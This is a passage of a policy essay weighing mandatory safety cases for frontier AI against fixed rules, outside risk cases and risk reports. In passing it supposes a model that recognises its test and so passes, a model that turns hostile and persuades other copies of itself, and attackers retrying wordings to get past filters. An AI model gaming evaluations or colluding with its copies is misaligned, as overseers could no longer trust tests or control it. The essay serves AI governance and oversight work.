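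Defenders of any method can blame its failures on bad practice, so a government considering a requirement needs to know how often companies would follow good practice under commercial pressure. The Nimrod example is not encouraging, because the people involved had decades of experience with the aircraft. A government also can't create a commitment to safety among managers by requiring a document, and the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites earlier work in which Leveson found that this commitment was the most important difference between organisations with high and low accident rates.

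Leveson objects to authors setting out to reach a particular conclusion. That is little reason to avoid writing the reasoning down, and outside reviewers need it in writing. A law could require a company to explain how dangerous its system is, show each step of its reasoning, and include the best reasons against release. But if permission to release the system depends on the answer, the company has a motive to write a one-sided document, and the motive is stronger the more it would lose by failing to show that the system is safe. A government that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore also has to pay for people to look for what the developers left out.

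### Is AI too different from aircraft?

Supporters of a requirement often point to aviation and nuclear power. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that these are poor analogies. Safety engineers mostly try to manage the complexity of systems made of parts they understand. AI companies hope to use safety cases to address risks from adversaries, which may be people or the models themselves. The systems may also be fairly simple apart from the model, whose workings nobody understands.

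A failure rate that might be acceptable if harmful requests were rare accidents can be too high when someone is attacking the system. Suppose two independent filters each let through 1% of harmful requests, so that both fail on one in 10,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting past both filters at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and one who learns from each attempt will probably need far fewer tries.

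Shlegeris has some support from safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cite research on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other. Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four types of safety argument, concedes that people don't typically use safety cases for security. He expects most evidence about AI to be a claim that capable people tried hard to find a way for things to go wrong and couldn't.

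In the 2024 discussion, one participant replied that people can't make a strong safety case for AI because they lack the skill, which alignment research is supposed to provide. On this view, comparing AI with aircraft is useful because it shows how far AI falls short of the assurance people expect from engineering. Another participant argued that companies under pressure from competitors should have to demonstrate acceptable risk regardless of what other industries do.

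This second reply is convincing. Shlegeris weakens the inference that safety cases will work for AI because they have worked for aircraft, but the possible harm justifies the burden of proof even without that inference. His objection does affect what a requirement should cover. If a developer's evidence is that a search found no ways to cause harm, the developer should have to say who searched, for how long and with what access.

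### Who decides what is good enough?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a political objection in the same discussion. A legislature can require AI companies to do specific things, or it can require them to provide a safety case and let a regulator decide what counts as adequate. The second approach gives the regulator great freedom. If the regulator cares little about the most important threats, it can approve a case that ignores them. Even if it cares, politicians can press it to find a reason to approve a case in the national interest.

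One reply was that companies and politicians can put pressure on any regulator. Ngo answered that specific rules are less vulnerable to this pressure, at least once the law has passed. He seems to be right. If a law requires 500 hours of testing by outsiders and a company arranges only 50, anyone who knows the figures can see the violation. But a regulator who accepts a weak argument can call the decision a matter of judgement. Buhl and colleagues also concede that fixed rules are easier to enforce, more transparent and cheaper to comply with.

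But fixed rules can be wrong or go out of date. Wilkinson points out that a set of rules implies that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is no easier to prove than a safety case. The company in the example could complete all 500 hours using a test that its new model recognises.

Clymer and colleagues propose a mixture in which regulators publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases and turn those guidelines into hard standards where possible. Auditors would monitor whether each case still holds, and its certificate would be revoked if new evidence invalidated the case. Feakins and colleagues oppose hard standards because they want safety cases to stay flexible, but this flexibility also gives the regulator the discretion Ngo worries about.

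Publishing the explicit argument, and the regulator's reasons for accepting it, would limit this discretion. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a regulator had accepted a claim about monitoring without evidence. Publication would not help with premises that depend on confidential evidence, and for those the quality of the regulator matters most. Both sides of the older debate agree that this quality matters a great deal. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of the method. Wilkinson, a defender of the method, complains that Leveson gives too little attention to the need for an effective regulator, and thinks that British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and pay than American ones.

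### Gaps that direct research

Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. His example, from his own work, is that a fault might be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. With invented figures, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 tests, but would occur about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. Clymer worries that a model that turned hostile in one such conversation might persuade other copies of itself to do the same. He concluded that developers may need to combine several models that don't share the same faults, and says he would not be considering this problem if he hadn't tried to work out a comprehensive safety case.

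Greenblatt thinks writing safety cases can also harm research, because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He worries that some of them are building tests that would support a safety case if the model passed, but wouldn't change anyone's actions if it failed. As a simple precaution, the developer could write down, before running a test, what it will do if the model fails.

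Clymer's example shows that trying to write a safety case can reveal a research problem. But no law required him to look for the problem, and he found it without publishing a case for a real model. Researchers can get much of this benefit from drafts and sketches, so the benefit is a better reason to practise writing safety cases than to make them compulsory.

### Risk cases and risk reports

To counter one-sided documents, Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. In the risk case, outside experts would argue that the system is dangerous. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. The two sides would reply to each other several times and meet in person. Regulators could base the process on the advisory committees of the FDA, the American drug regulator, where outside experts formally vote and the public can often take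 part. Regulators could also fund the experts who argue the risk case, so that it gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They mention this only briefly and do not give the ministry's reasons. More importantly, the earlier proposal differs from that of Clymer and colleagues, despite the shared name. According to Risktec, Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case" to emphasise that its purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The document would be succinct and easy to understand, and would give reasonable confirmation that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. That definition does not require an independent opponent. The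 ministry's rejection is therefore weak evidence against the proposal by Clymer and colleagues.

The stronger objection to having outsiders write a risk case is that they may lack the evidence to write a good one. If reviewers then treat a weak risk case as a sign of safety, the burden of proof moves back to the critics. To prevent this, regulators would have to give the outside experts access to the model, the test records and the staff, and note what the experts could not examine. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4 suggests that this can work, but Anthropic took part voluntarily and METR signed a confidentiality agreement.

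Greenblatt would ask companies for a risk report instead. It would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The report wouldn't have to state an overall level of risk. Outside reviewers without a financial interest would comment on the evidence and on anything the company had removed from the public version. Greenblatt argues that a list of evidence is more useful than an argument for safety when experts disagree so widely about the risks. Clymer has also said risk reports are the better framing in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more.

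Greenblatt objects to making the safety case the main focus, but he suggests that developers should plausibly try to write one to be included and criticized in the risk report. He also wants them to say so when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. Feakins and colleagues overstate his position when they describe him as saying that safety cases are not useful tools.

A risk report that includes a safety case would answer several of the objections. The report gives outsiders evidence that the company might leave out of an argument for safety, and the safety case shows how the company reasoned from that evidence to its decision. Without the safety case, a company could publish 200 pages of evidence and never explain why it thought release was acceptable.

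### What laws and codes require

Safety case requirements are well established in other industries. Feakins and colleagues mention the British offshore regulations of 1992, and Hobbs notes that the standards EN 50129 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars also require safety cases. The railway standard comes closest to prescribing a form because it divides the document into set parts, but it doesn't require a GSN diagram. According to Wilkinson, the offshore rules specify what a safety case must contain, but the company chooses its own arguments, which the regulator scrutinizes.

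Feakins and colleagues reported in early 2026 that they had found no comparable regulations or standards for frontier AI. The closest equivalent is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it commit to using scenarios to justify the risks they accept, but they don't have to use a particular notation or write out each inference. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. A company can publish both without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's guidelines for safety documentation during training are voluntary.

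A law could require more explicit reasoning without prescribing a diagram. It could oblige the developer to state each claim separately, with its evidence, the assumptions it depends on and any serious doubts that remain. Numbered paragraphs or a list of risk pathways with a reason for every rating would meet this requirement, but a page stating that the company's specialists are satisfied would not.
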